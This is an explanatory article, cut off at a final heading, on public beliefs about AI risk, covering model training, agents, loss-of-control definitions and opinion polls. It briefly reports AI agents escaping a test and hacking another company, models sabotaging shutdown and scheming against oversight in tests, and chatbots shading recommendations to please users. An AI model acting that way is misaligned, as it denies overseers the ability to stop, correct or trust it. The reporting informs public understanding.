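# Public Understanding of AI Risk: Is AI Just a Tool, Will It Obey, and Do Humans Stay in Control?

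## What do "superintelligence", "control" and "misconception" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the possibility that AI systems cause serious harm, because people use them for harmful ends, because they malfunction, or because they act in ways that nobody intended and nobody can easily stop. People worried about machines taking control before AI existed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recounts that Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, wrote about this possibility and cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Almost a billion people now use AI systems, and those who hear about the risks tend to ask whether AI is only a tool, whether it will do as it is told, whether someone can switch it off, and whether humans stay in charge. The answers depend on how these systems come to behave as they do, and on the meaning of a few words that specialists and the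 public often use differently.

### How developers train a language model

Most current systems are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its "weight", that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. Large models have billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

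Training sets the network's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages. In the first, pre-training, developers gather an immense body of text from across the internet and train the network to predict it. The network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to each word that might come next. A training program then computes a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that really came next. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. For each weight, the program works out which direction would have made the penalty smaller and moves the weight a tiny step that way. It repeats this for billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks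 or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers add a second stage, called post-training. They train the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training program strengthens whatever led to the ones that score well. The scores may come from human ratings or, for mathematics and computer code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct.

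This is why "programmed" is a misleading word. A programmer at a bank writes the rule that charges a fee for an overdraft, and if the fee is wrong, she can find the line and change it. A language model has no line of code that makes it polite or makes it refuse a request. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model trained on enough nineteenth-century romantic poetry, which can recognise new poems in that style and write more of them, although nobody has written down rules for the style. People write the training procedure, choose the data and decide what earns a high score. The model's behaviour results from all three, and developers can't fully predict or control it, so they learn much of what a model does by testing it.

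Companies do write some ordinary software rules around a model, such as filters that block harmful requests. They also put plain-language instructions in front of the user's question. These instructions are also input text, so they make some outputs more likely and others less likely, but they don't bind the model the way code binds a bank's computer.

### From model to agent

A model on its own turns one input into one output. If someone asks it to plan a trip, it produces an itinerary and then does nothing until that person types again. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions itself, usually with software tools. Developers can build an agent from the same model.

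Suppose a user types, "Book me the cheapest train to Lyon on Friday." The developers have connected the model to a web browser and a means of payment, and have given it written instructions for requesting each one. The model first outputs a request to search for trains. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call "scaffolding", recognises the request, runs the search and adds the results to the text so far. The software then feeds all of this text back into the model, which might next request to open a page, and after that to fill in a form. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a message that the job is finished or the software reaches a limit on the number of turns. Bengio and colleagues mention Manus AI, a popular agent that searches the web, develops software and makes purchases online.

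At every turn the model is still producing text that fits the text before it, as it did in training. Only now some of the text spends money. The user has chosen the destination and left the steps open, and may never see most of them, which makes it harder to step in before a mistake does damage. (Whether such a system is still "just a tool" is a separate argument.)

### Superintelligence, alignment, misuse and loss of control

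Superintelligence means a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Superiority at one task isn't enough. A pocket calculator beats everyone alive at arithmetic, as *Superintelligence is coming soon*, an AI Myths web page critical of the idea, points out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made the term widely known, defined it as minds that far outperform the best humans across many very general domains. A survey of AI scientists defined it as AI that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar because it only has to equal humans at all or almost all mental tasks. None of these definitions requires consciousness or a robot body.

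The link between superintelligence and control goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, and much of the later debate is about that condition.

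Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. Developers and users may want different things, as when a user asks for software that locks a hospital's files for ransom and the model refuses, as its developer intended. So the claim that a system is "aligned" is incomplete unless it specifies whose intentions the system pursues. Some researchers also include the intentions of particular communities or of society as a whole.

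Misuse is harm that people deliberately use AI to cause. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot readily correct or stop them. For example, a man who sets his dog on a neighbour has misused it, and the dog has obeyed him. If the dog slips its lead, runs at a flock of sheep and ignores his whistle, he has lost control of it, even if he meant no harm. An obedient AI therefore offers no protection against misuse, and may make it easier. Laws and penalties for the man address misuse, while loss of control calls for better training and a stronger lead for the dog. Misuse can also lead to loss of control, since a person could deliberately build or instruct an AI system to escape human control.

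Published definitions of loss of control differ in how severe a case must be to count. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts that wording because it confines the term to catastrophic cases, which call for a different and more urgent response. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers more broadly to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", in the version that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces. An agent that kept working for an afternoon after its operators told it to stop would seem to meet the European definition but fall far short of the narrower one. On evidence published before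 December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for the severe kind of loss of control, and they treated cases of AI behaving in unintended ways as a separate matter. Someone who reports such a case as loss of control and someone who denies that control has ever been lost may therefore both be right by their own definitions.

### Why lists of AI myths contradict one another

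Anyone who calls a belief a misconception claims to know better, and several organisations have done so in published lists of AI myths that contradict one another. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, an undated page from a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, lists as myths the beliefs that machines can't have goals and that they can't control humans. AI Myths, a website from 2020, lists as myths the beliefs that AI has agency and that superintelligence is coming soon. ITIF (2016), a technology-policy think tank, placed the destruction of humanity in a "parade of horribles" and blamed the alarm on fear of technology, opportunism or ignorance. Google has listed "AI is approaching human intelligence" as a myth. On the other side, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, catalogued objections such as "AI can be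 just a tool" and "we can always just turn it off", and compared people who deny AI risk to those who deny climate change.

Some of this conflict disappears on a closer reading. The Future of Life Institute uses "goals" in the narrow sense in which a heat-seeking missile has the goal of hitting its target, while AI Myths objects to headlines that describe software as acting of its own accord and from its own desires. These points are compatible. The disagreement over superintelligence is also smaller than the headings suggest. The institute calls it a myth that we know superhuman AI will arrive this century, and also a myth that we know it won't. AI Myths is mostly attacking the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a merger of humans and machines by 2045, and it concedes that nobody can definitively refute such speculation. Both organisations accept that the future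 is uncertain, and they differ mainly over which members of the public need to be reminded of that.

The Future of Life Institute and AI Myths do disagree about whether intelligence brings control. The Institute argues that it does, as humans control tigers by being smarter rather than stronger. AI Myths relies on the AI researcher François Chollet, who holds that intelligence is always specialised for some body and environment, and that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a clever person does. Otherwise, he argues, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have exceptional power over the world, and they don't. His argument weakens the idea that intelligence alone is enough to gain control. It is less persuasive about an AI that runs as many copies, works faster than people and has access to money and computers, because no clever individual has had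 those advantages. Still, the tiger analogy doesn't establish that such an AI would take control, and neither side has enough evidence to call the other's view a myth.

A list of AI misconceptions fairly records what its compilers were tired of hearing, which makes it a poor sample of what the public gets wrong. Leufer explains in *The project* that he compiled AI Myths during a Mozilla fellowship hosted by Access Now, a digital rights organisation. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Myths* (2020), discussions at a 2019 conference in Tunis helped to decide which myths to tackle. People who work on surveillance and discrimination will naturally notice talk of distant superintelligence that draws attention away from those problems, while people who work on extreme risks notice when those risks are dismissed.

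Lists of misconceptions about AI also go out of date. AI Myths stated that "we only have narrow AI", meaning systems that each do one task and are useless at any other. That was a reasonable description in 2020, but by 2026 Bengio and colleagues were describing single models that converse, write code and solve graduate-level science problems, though unevenly and with some basic failures. The Future of Life Institute lists as a myth the idea that people who worry about AI think superhuman AI is only a few years away, but quite a few of them now do think so.

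### Three grades of claim

Grading each claim as wrong as stated, partly right, or unresolved among experts is better than calling it true or false, which would repeat the faults of these lists.

A belief is wrong as stated when the available evidence contradicts its ordinary meaning. One example is the belief that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, which 45% of respondents held in a survey discussed in *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026). Some products do fetch documents and give them to the model as extra input, but the model still composes the answer word by word and can include statements that appear in none of the documents. Someone who thinks the answer is a stored record will trust it too much.

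"AI does what people programmed it to do" is partly right. AI Myths comes close to this claim when it describes AI systems as "programmed and calibrated to achieve certain results". It rightly emphasizes human choices, using the example of the headline "AI can now design cities". In the work behind that headline, researchers collected people's opinions of street photographs and used software to edit the "ugly" streets until they resembled the "beautiful" ones. The headline doesn't show whose opinions they collected. Every AI system involves human choices of this kind, and the people who make them remain responsible. But the claim is wrong about results, because developers choose the data and the scoring, and the trained model then does some things that they neither chose nor foresaw. People who hear only about the developers' choices will expect the company to be able to correct any fault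 by editing a line of code, while those who hear only about the unforeseen behavior may excuse the company altogether.

Other questions remain open because people who know the evidence still disagree. One is when superintelligence will arrive, if it ever does. The Future of Life Institute reports that AI researchers at a 2015 conference gave a median date of 2045 for human-level AI, though some guessed hundreds of years or more. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser, who then directed a research institute devoted to AI risk, urged readers to distrust confident claims that it is near or that it is far off. "Open" doesn't mean that the odds are even, or that any opinion is as good as another. Whether a claim is open also depends on its exact wording. "Superintelligence may come within twenty years" is open, but "scientists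 know that it will" and "scientists know that it won't" are both wrong.

The third grade depends on who counts as an expert. Yampolskiy argues that most AI researchers are the wrong people to ask, because building AI is a different skill from making it safe, just as an expert on cement may know little about where to put emergency exits. He has a point, but people who doubt a danger seldom make a career of studying it, so a poll of only safety researchers would find agreement partly because of whom it left out. His comparison with climate denial has another weakness, which he largely acknowledges. The evidence about superintelligence is weaker than the evidence about existing AI, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet. When AI developers and safety researchers disagree about such a system, neither group's confidence is enough to settle the question.

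## What does the public believe about AI and human control?

Most Americans worry that AI could one day threaten human survival, and about eight in ten want their government to keep it under human control. It is harder to establish whether they think anyone controls it today, because pollsters have mostly asked about hopes and fears. Answers also vary with the wording of the question, the answer options and how pollsters recruited respondents. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warned of these effects in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a research review for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They also found few good studies that repeat the same questions over time, and very little research from outside North America and Europe.

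### More people fear misuse than machines acting alone

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults released on 30 September, found that 73% were "very" (38%) or "somewhat" concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% had little or no concern. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity.

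The 33% figure leaves out people who fear both dangers but fear misuse more, because respondents had to pick the greater worry. A German poll conducted in November 2026 by Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, asked 1,006 people aged 16 and over about each danger separately. etailment's *KI-Sicherheit* (2026) reported that 80% saw AI in the wrong hands as a danger to humanity, while 49% feared that an AI acting on its own could wipe humanity out. Those shares add up to 129%, so at least 29% of respondents must hold both fears. As in the United States, more people feared misuse, but the fear of autonomous AI looks much more common when people don't have to rank it.

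People also express a fair amount of optimism about AI. In the German poll, 56% saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk for humanity. When asked about systems that plan and act by themselves, 47% were confident and 49% were worried. In the United States, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that most people worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but that many are optimistic about scientific advances. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% of Americans expected AI to benefit medical research, but only 19% expected it to benefit the economy.

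### Slow down, or stop?

A majority of Americans think AI is moving too fast. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults over the four days to 20 September, 55% said slowing AI down would be good and 13% said it would be bad (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). When Quinnipiac offered four courses of action for American AI companies, 47% of respondents wanted them to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

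The three results (64%, 55% and 77%) are closer than they look, because nearly a third of the people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll weren't sure or didn't answer. Among those who took a side, about four in five wanted a slowdown. Comparing the polls this way is useful, but it leaves out many people who hadn't made up their minds.

Support for a complete halt depends heavily on the alternative offered. The clearest evidence comes from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Given a choice between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative to a ban was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of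 Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes an earlier American survey in which respondents rated each policy separately, and 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

The share of Americans who would halt advanced AI is nearly two-thirds or about a fifth, depending on the question asked, so campaigners and their opponents can both cite accurate figures that favor their side. Support for some kind of regulation varies much less. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, just 8% preferred no regulation to mandatory standards, and support for federal oversight stayed between 59% and 78% across eight versions of the question.

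### Six ways to ask about catastrophe

Pollsters in the United States and elsewhere have asked people whether AI might destroy humanity or escape human control. The polling company Russian Field and the popular-science outlet Naked Science surveyed 1,800 Russian adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026, and Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* published the results. Aktuálně.cz's *Skoro třetina lidí očekává, že se AI obrátí proti lidstvu* reported in December on an online poll of 512 adults by the Czech agency STEM/MARK. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covered an American poll in mid-September, and the Future of Life Institute cites another by the polling company YouGov from March 2025.

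| Poll | What respondents had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, September 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll) | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| United States, September 2026 (The Express Tribune) | How great the risk is that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds: at least a moderate risk |
| Russia, November 2026 (Komsomolskaya Pravda) | Whether fears of AI getting out of human control are justified or exaggerated | 59% justified, 31% exaggerated |
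| Germany, November 2026 (etailment) | Whether they fear that AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity | 49% |
| United States, March 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | Whether they are concerned that AI could end the human race | 37% |
| Czech Republic, December 2026 (Aktuálně.cz) | Which of several futures they expect | 31%: AI escapes control and acts against people |

The questions in the table are worded too differently to rank countries by how worried they are. Someone can be "somewhat concerned" about a disaster without expecting it to happen, and Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" covers even a small chance. The Czech respondents were asked what they thought would happen, which is a much stronger claim to agree with, so their 31% is in some ways the most alarming of the six figures. Real differences between countries do exist. Dreksler and colleagues note that people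 in China and India are often more positive about AI than Americans and Britons.

The figures of 37% and 73% for American fear of extinction, recorded eighteen months apart, come from different questions, so they don't show that fear doubled. Quinnipiac has repeated a milder question, about whether AI will do more harm than good, and the share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 53% in September 2026. The September figure was little changed from March 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the later news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Much of the pessimism therefore seems to predate the most dramatic news. The share of people telling Reuters/Ipsos that AI is harming society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September,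 but a change that small could be chance.

Older people are more worried about AI in several polls, but younger people are more worried in others. In Germany, 61% of people aged 65 and over feared extinction, compared with 34% of those under 30. In Russia, 68% of people over 60 thought fears of losing control were justified, compared with 49% of the youngest adults. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters over 65 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. But the Associated Press poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, according to the Los Angeles Times version of the report, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, found that 57% of 18- to 25-year-olds thought AI was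 very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those 65 and over.

Perhaps older people find it easier to believe that a machine could escape human control, while younger people have more working years ahead for AI to disrupt. That would explain most of these results, but not the AI Policy Institute's, because its question was about excitement and concern in general. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in who answered.

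### Who answers polls about AI

Many of these surveys recruit from opt-in panels of people who signed up to answer questionnaires, often for a small payment. The AI Policy Institute used such panels, supplied by Cint. A random sample can also include people who never signed up for a panel. Pollsters who use opt-in panels try to correct for this difference by weighting the responses. For example, if too few older people reply, each older respondent counts for more.

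Weighting can't do much about a difference that the pollster hasn't measured, and for a survey about AI the obvious one is familiarity with computers. Two American surveys from 2025 found very different levels of AI use. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 adults in August, and Mishra reports that about 30% used AI chatbots at least sometimes. Weeks later, a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which reached 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel, found that 46% used AI tools every week or more. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm's own account, shows that its question also counted image generators and AI assistants, so some of the gap is due to wording. Even so, it is odd that one survey found more weekly users than the other found people who used AI at least sometimes. Researchers at Rutgers University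 later sensibly weighted their sample by internet use as well as by age, education and region.

A poll's margin of error doesn't cover this problem, because it allows only for chance variation in a random sample. For a random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ *n*). With 1,800 people that is 2.31 percentage points, the figure the Russian pollsters gave, and with 2,000 it is 2.2, the figure in the Future of Life Institute's survey. The AI Policy Institute more cautiously reported 4.2 points for its 1,007 voters, where the formula gives 3.1. A margin of 4.2 points is what the formula gives for a random sample of about 540. Even that larger margin is valid only if people on opt-in panels think like everybody else once the results are weighted.

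No plausible fault in the sample would turn the largest majorities, such as the 86% who support an off switch, into minorities. But sampling faults do matter for results near 50%, and for any comparison between two polls that rests on a gap of five or ten points.

### Wanting control and believing that it exists

The largest majorities in these polls favor keeping AI under human control. In Germany, 92% wanted every AI system to have an emergency off switch, including more than 90% of every age group. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. According to Ortutay and Sanders, about eight in ten Americans think it extremely or very important that the government ensures AI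 stays under human control. Roughly as many say the same about protecting workers, the other top priority.

The American off-switch question was easy to agree with. Respondents could only agree, disagree or say they weren't sure, and people tend to agree with a statement when someone reads it to them, particularly if it would require nothing of them. The institute didn't specify what kind of switch it meant, though its report mentions methods as different as controlling access to specialised chips and cutting the power to a data centre. Its third statement about control, which won 84% agreement, combined the claims that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed, so voters couldn't show that they accepted only one of them.

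Questions that attach a price are better evidence, and the majorities survive them. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In the Reuters/Ipsos poll 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. People want control at closer range, too. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, in which fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, unsupervised, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Around half would keep it out of those decisions altogether. (People are more relaxed about medical scans if a professional supervises, as CBS News' *Americans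 wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reported.)

We can't tell from the overwhelming support for an off switch whether people think AI systems already have one. Almost everyone wants cars to have brakes, and almost everyone believes they already do. Some of the 92% of Germans who favor an off switch may think no AI system has one, while others may think all of them do and the law should keep it that way.

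The Czech poll comes closer because it asked people what they expected. Besides the 31% who thought AI would escape human control and act against people, 12% thought it would escape and still do humanity good, so 43% expected humans to lose control. Only 21% said outright that AI would stay under human control, but another 15% expected people to restrict or halt its development, and 7% expected no great change from today. Both of those outcomes seem to leave humans in charge, and adding them to the 21% also gives 43%. The remaining 14% had no clear view. The headline that nearly a third expect AI to turn on humanity is accurate, but it omits that respondents were evenly split on whether humans would keep control.

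Most Americans have little trust in the companies that develop AI. A Quinnipiac poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a Pew Research Center survey summarised by Search Engine Journal, about six in ten had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. About half of respondents to a Future of Life Institute survey expected advanced AI to arrive quickly and with minimal safeguards. This distrust doesn't necessarily mean people believe AI is out of control. A person may distrust a company because she thinks it controls its AI completely and will use it against her.

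### Worry that people bring up themselves

A survey question about human extinction makes people think about a subject they may not have considered recently. There are signs of this in the Future of Life Institute's survey, where only about half of the respondents had thought about AI's long-term effects on society with any frequency, but a clear majority said they were concerned about them. Among those who knew least about what AI can do, many had hardly considered the subject, yet 70% were concerned. Their concern may well have been sincere, but an opinion someone forms while answering a survey tells us less about what is on their mind than one they already had.

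Even rankings of fears depend on what the survey asks. Chapman University in California runs a yearly survey of what Americans fear, and in April 2026 NORC put its questions to 1,221 adults. Gazzetta.gr reported the results under the headline *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* ("Artificial intelligence entered the 10 biggest fears for the first time"). This was also the first year in which the researchers asked specifically about AI. The fear that AI will harm politics came third with 51.9%, behind corrupt officials (61.1%) and a new world war (58%), and almost level with the fear that a loved one will fall seriously ill (51.8%). The fear that AI will harm the economy came seventh. The AI fears in the top ten were therefore about politics and the economy rather than machines escaping control.

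In open-ended interviews with reporters, people tend to raise those nearer worries first. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his chief concern was losing his job, and pictured driverless lorries running on the motorway day and night. Stephanie Stewart, who teaches science in Utah, talked about children and privacy. Kelly Opp, a Republican in Albuquerque, thought AI might make people lazy and weaken their personal connections, although the speed of its development didn't bother her. Theusch also mentioned *The Terminator*, the film about murderous robots, and said there was nothing he could do to control where AI was going. Three people chosen by journalists are weak evidence of public opinion. To measure unprompted worry, a pollster would have to ask what, if anything, troubles people about AI before naming any dangers.

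### "Can only do what humans tell them to do"

In October 2025, Eom and colleagues asked 2,519 American adults what today's AI systems can do, in a web survey they describe as nationally representative. 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33.3% disagreed and 25.2% did neither. Only 7.4% agreed strongly.

The researchers take this as a sign that Americans see generative AI as having limited autonomy. That is probably right, but the statement is ambiguous. It could mean that a chatbot does nothing until somebody types a request, which is true of a language model on its own, or that the system never departs from its instructions, which is a much stronger claim. It also doesn't specify whether the instructions come from the user or the company that trained the model. Two people who understand AI equally well could therefore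 give opposite answers.

The same respondents were much surer about responsibility. About 65% agreed that people should hold generative AI systems responsible for the consequences of the systems' decisions, and 25% of all respondents agreed strongly.

The people who said that a machine only follows orders and the people who blamed it for the outcome may be largely different. The two shares add up to just under 107%, so the figures prove only that at least about 7% of respondents agreed with both statements, which seem contradictory. A habit of agreeing can't fully explain the answers, since most respondents rejected other statements in the same list, such as that these systems can tell right from wrong. Some who blamed the machine may have meant that the company should answer for what its product does. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues,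 2026) cites earlier research in which people overwhelmingly blamed developers or users when an algorithm caused harm.

The questionnaire's wording may also have influenced people's answers. Just before the questions on generative AI, respondents read that it is "a tool that can produce unique and original creations". They had read earlier, in a description of AI in general, that some of these technologies "can do what they need to do without human supervision". The first phrase suggests an obedient instrument and the second an independent machine, and the results don't show which had more effect.

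### What people know about how chatbots work

When the Searchlight Institute asked how a chatbot answers questions, 45% of respondents said it looks the answer up in a database. Only 28% chose the intended answer, that it guesses which words should come next, according to Mishra's analysis of the data. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the intended answer.

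A question about how AI learns to write is more directly relevant to control. A third of respondents thought that programmers had written rules for it, as they do for ordinary software. Only 39% knew that the system had learned from huge amounts of text. The 23% who said that people typed in answers to millions of questions were wrong about the main method but partly right, because developers do use human-written answers in post-training.

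Mishra also concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, because only 51% could say what "hallucination" means. This seems too harsh, since 74% of people in the Wisconsin survey two months later agreed that even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong, though fewer than half had heard people say that AI can hallucinate. The 74% may overstate awareness, because agreeing with a statement is easier than defining a term. Even so, many people know about the problem without knowing the term. Others trust careful prompts too much: 18% agreed that a well-written prompt will always get the truth out of an AI, and 31% neither agreed nor disagreed.

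People seem to notice faults in a chatbot's answers more than the developer's decisions behind them. Li and colleagues gave 960 Americans, recruited through the paid-survey site Prolific, realistic stories about an imaginary chatbot. Participants widely recognised failures such as invented facts, but were often unaware of problems that begin with the developer, such as careless collection of training data. This may help explain why it sounds plausible that AI systems do "what humans tell them to do", since users see their own instructions but not the training.

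Daily AI users don't seem to know much more about AI than the public overall, though they are far more confident that they understand it. In the Rutgers survey, respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average. Daily users got 49% right, although 82% of them said they understood the basics, compared with 59% of all respondents. If respondents had to choose between "accurate" and "inaccurate", random guessing would have scored about 50%. If they could also answer "don't know", their scores are better than that comparison suggests.

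### Who decides the correct answer?

Some knowledge tests are harder to mark. The Future of Life Institute asked survey respondents about 16 things that AI might do, and whether it already can, will be able to within some number of years, or never will. For both deceiving humans and acting to prevent its own shutdown, the answer marked correct was that AI already can. Just under half of respondents gave that answer for deception, and fewer did for preventing shutdown.

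Controlled tests cited by the AI Policy Institute support that marking. In them, advanced models sabotaged shutdown instructions and schemed against oversight. If "can" means that a system has done it at least once in a test, the answer is reasonably settled. But a respondent might think that deceiving requires an intention, which she doesn't believe a machine has, or that preventing a shutdown means succeeding against people determined to carry it out. Her "never" would still be overconfident, but her "not yet" could be a sensible reply to the question as she understood it. Her answer wouldn't distinguish her from someone who has never heard of the experiments.

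The marking matters because the institute draws a political conclusion from the scores, that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Among high scorers, 77% thought that AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman systems, against 52% of low scorers. This is partly circular, because anyone already inclined to suspect AI of deception and resistance gains two of the 16 points for it. Those two points can't explain everything, though. High scorers were also keener on some benefits, with 91% counting cures for diseases as a good reason to develop expert-level AI, against 68% of low scorers, so they may just have had firmer opinions. The results also look different when people rate their own knowledge. Among those who described theirs as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development.

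The institute's descriptions could also have influenced the replies. Before judging superhuman AI, respondents read that it could "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations" and that many researchers think it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The text gave both sides, saying that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. But it described a hypothetical technology's abilities as definite, so people who doubt that such a machine is possible had to imagine that it was before giving an opinion. In the survey, 64% wanted superhuman AI held back until it is proven safe, or never built. Giving half the sample a shorter, plainer description would show how much the institute's wording affected that figure.

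## Is AI just a tool?

People who call AI "just a tool" may mean that it has no goals of its own, that a person chooses each step it takes, or that people are responsible for what it does. One of these can be true while another is false. A driverless taxi has no goals of its own, but its passenger chooses only the destination and probably won't be held responsible if it hits a cyclist. The 41.5% of Americans who agreed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do could have meant any of the three.

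### One job, done by a chatbot and by an agent

Suppose a café's fridge breaks down on a Tuesday. The owner wants a new one for under £900, delivered by Friday. She can ask a chatbot for advice, or give the job to an agent that has a web browser and the café's bank card.

| Decision | With a chatbot | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What to buy, by when and for how much | Owner | Owner |
| Which shops to look at | Chatbot suggests, owner decides | Agent |
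| Which fridge to order | Chatbot lists three, owner decides | Agent |
| What to do when that fridge is out of stock | Owner | Agent |
| Whether to accept the shop's terms and pay | Owner | Agent, unless the software asks her first |
| When the job is finished | Owner | Agent |

The chatbot has some influence, since she'll probably buy one of the three fridges on its list, but nothing happens until she acts. With the agent, she makes the decisions in the top row and may never learn about some of the others. If the only shop that can deliver by Friday insists on a two-year service contract, the agent might accept it, because her £900 limit applied only to the fridge. She would have good reason to be annoyed, even though the agent did nothing she had ruled out.

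The developers could have made the software stop and ask her before any payment. The number of steps a person chooses therefore depends partly on the software's designers, and some leave very few. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, described the rapid spread of OpenClaw, a free agent released in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer and is meant to act on its own initiative. Agents like this have access to the user's files and online accounts, and they were becoming popular with software developers and IT workers.

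### Karnofsky's "tool mode"

The distinction between tools and agents became central to the debate about AI risk well before chatbots like these existed. People kept asking GiveWell, which evaluates charities, to assess the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, declined to recommend the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), partly because he thought it had overlooked a safer kind of AI.

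Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He distinguished a tool from an agent by what each does after calculating which action, A, would most increase some quantity, P, based on a set of data, D. A tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions scored well, while an agent carries out A. Because a tool has no instruction to increase P in the world, Karnofsky considered it a category error to say that it "wants" anything, and he saw no reason to expect its summary to deceive.

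Karnofsky thought this should be the default picture of very advanced AI, because in nearly all software programmers can separate the calculation from the action and leave the action out. Some people had objected that a tool would have to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. Others told him that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He accepted that this might happen, but said the remedy would be security measures to stop them, since anyone that reckless would also ignore theories of safe design. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and agreed that the institute's writings had not dealt with the tool argument clearly.

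Half of Karnofsky's definition fits today's systems well, because removing the software that executes a language model's commands turns the agent back into something that only produces text.

The other half, the transparent summary, fits language models badly. Google Maps adds up distances and traffic delays that an engineer can inspect, while a language model's recommendation comes from billions of weights that nobody can inspect in the same way. Training on human ratings also makes the model favour wording that pleases people, where Karnofsky expected a plain display. A chatbot with no plan to mislead the café owner may still recommend the fridge in terms that make its drawbacks easy to miss.

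### Why people turn tools into agents

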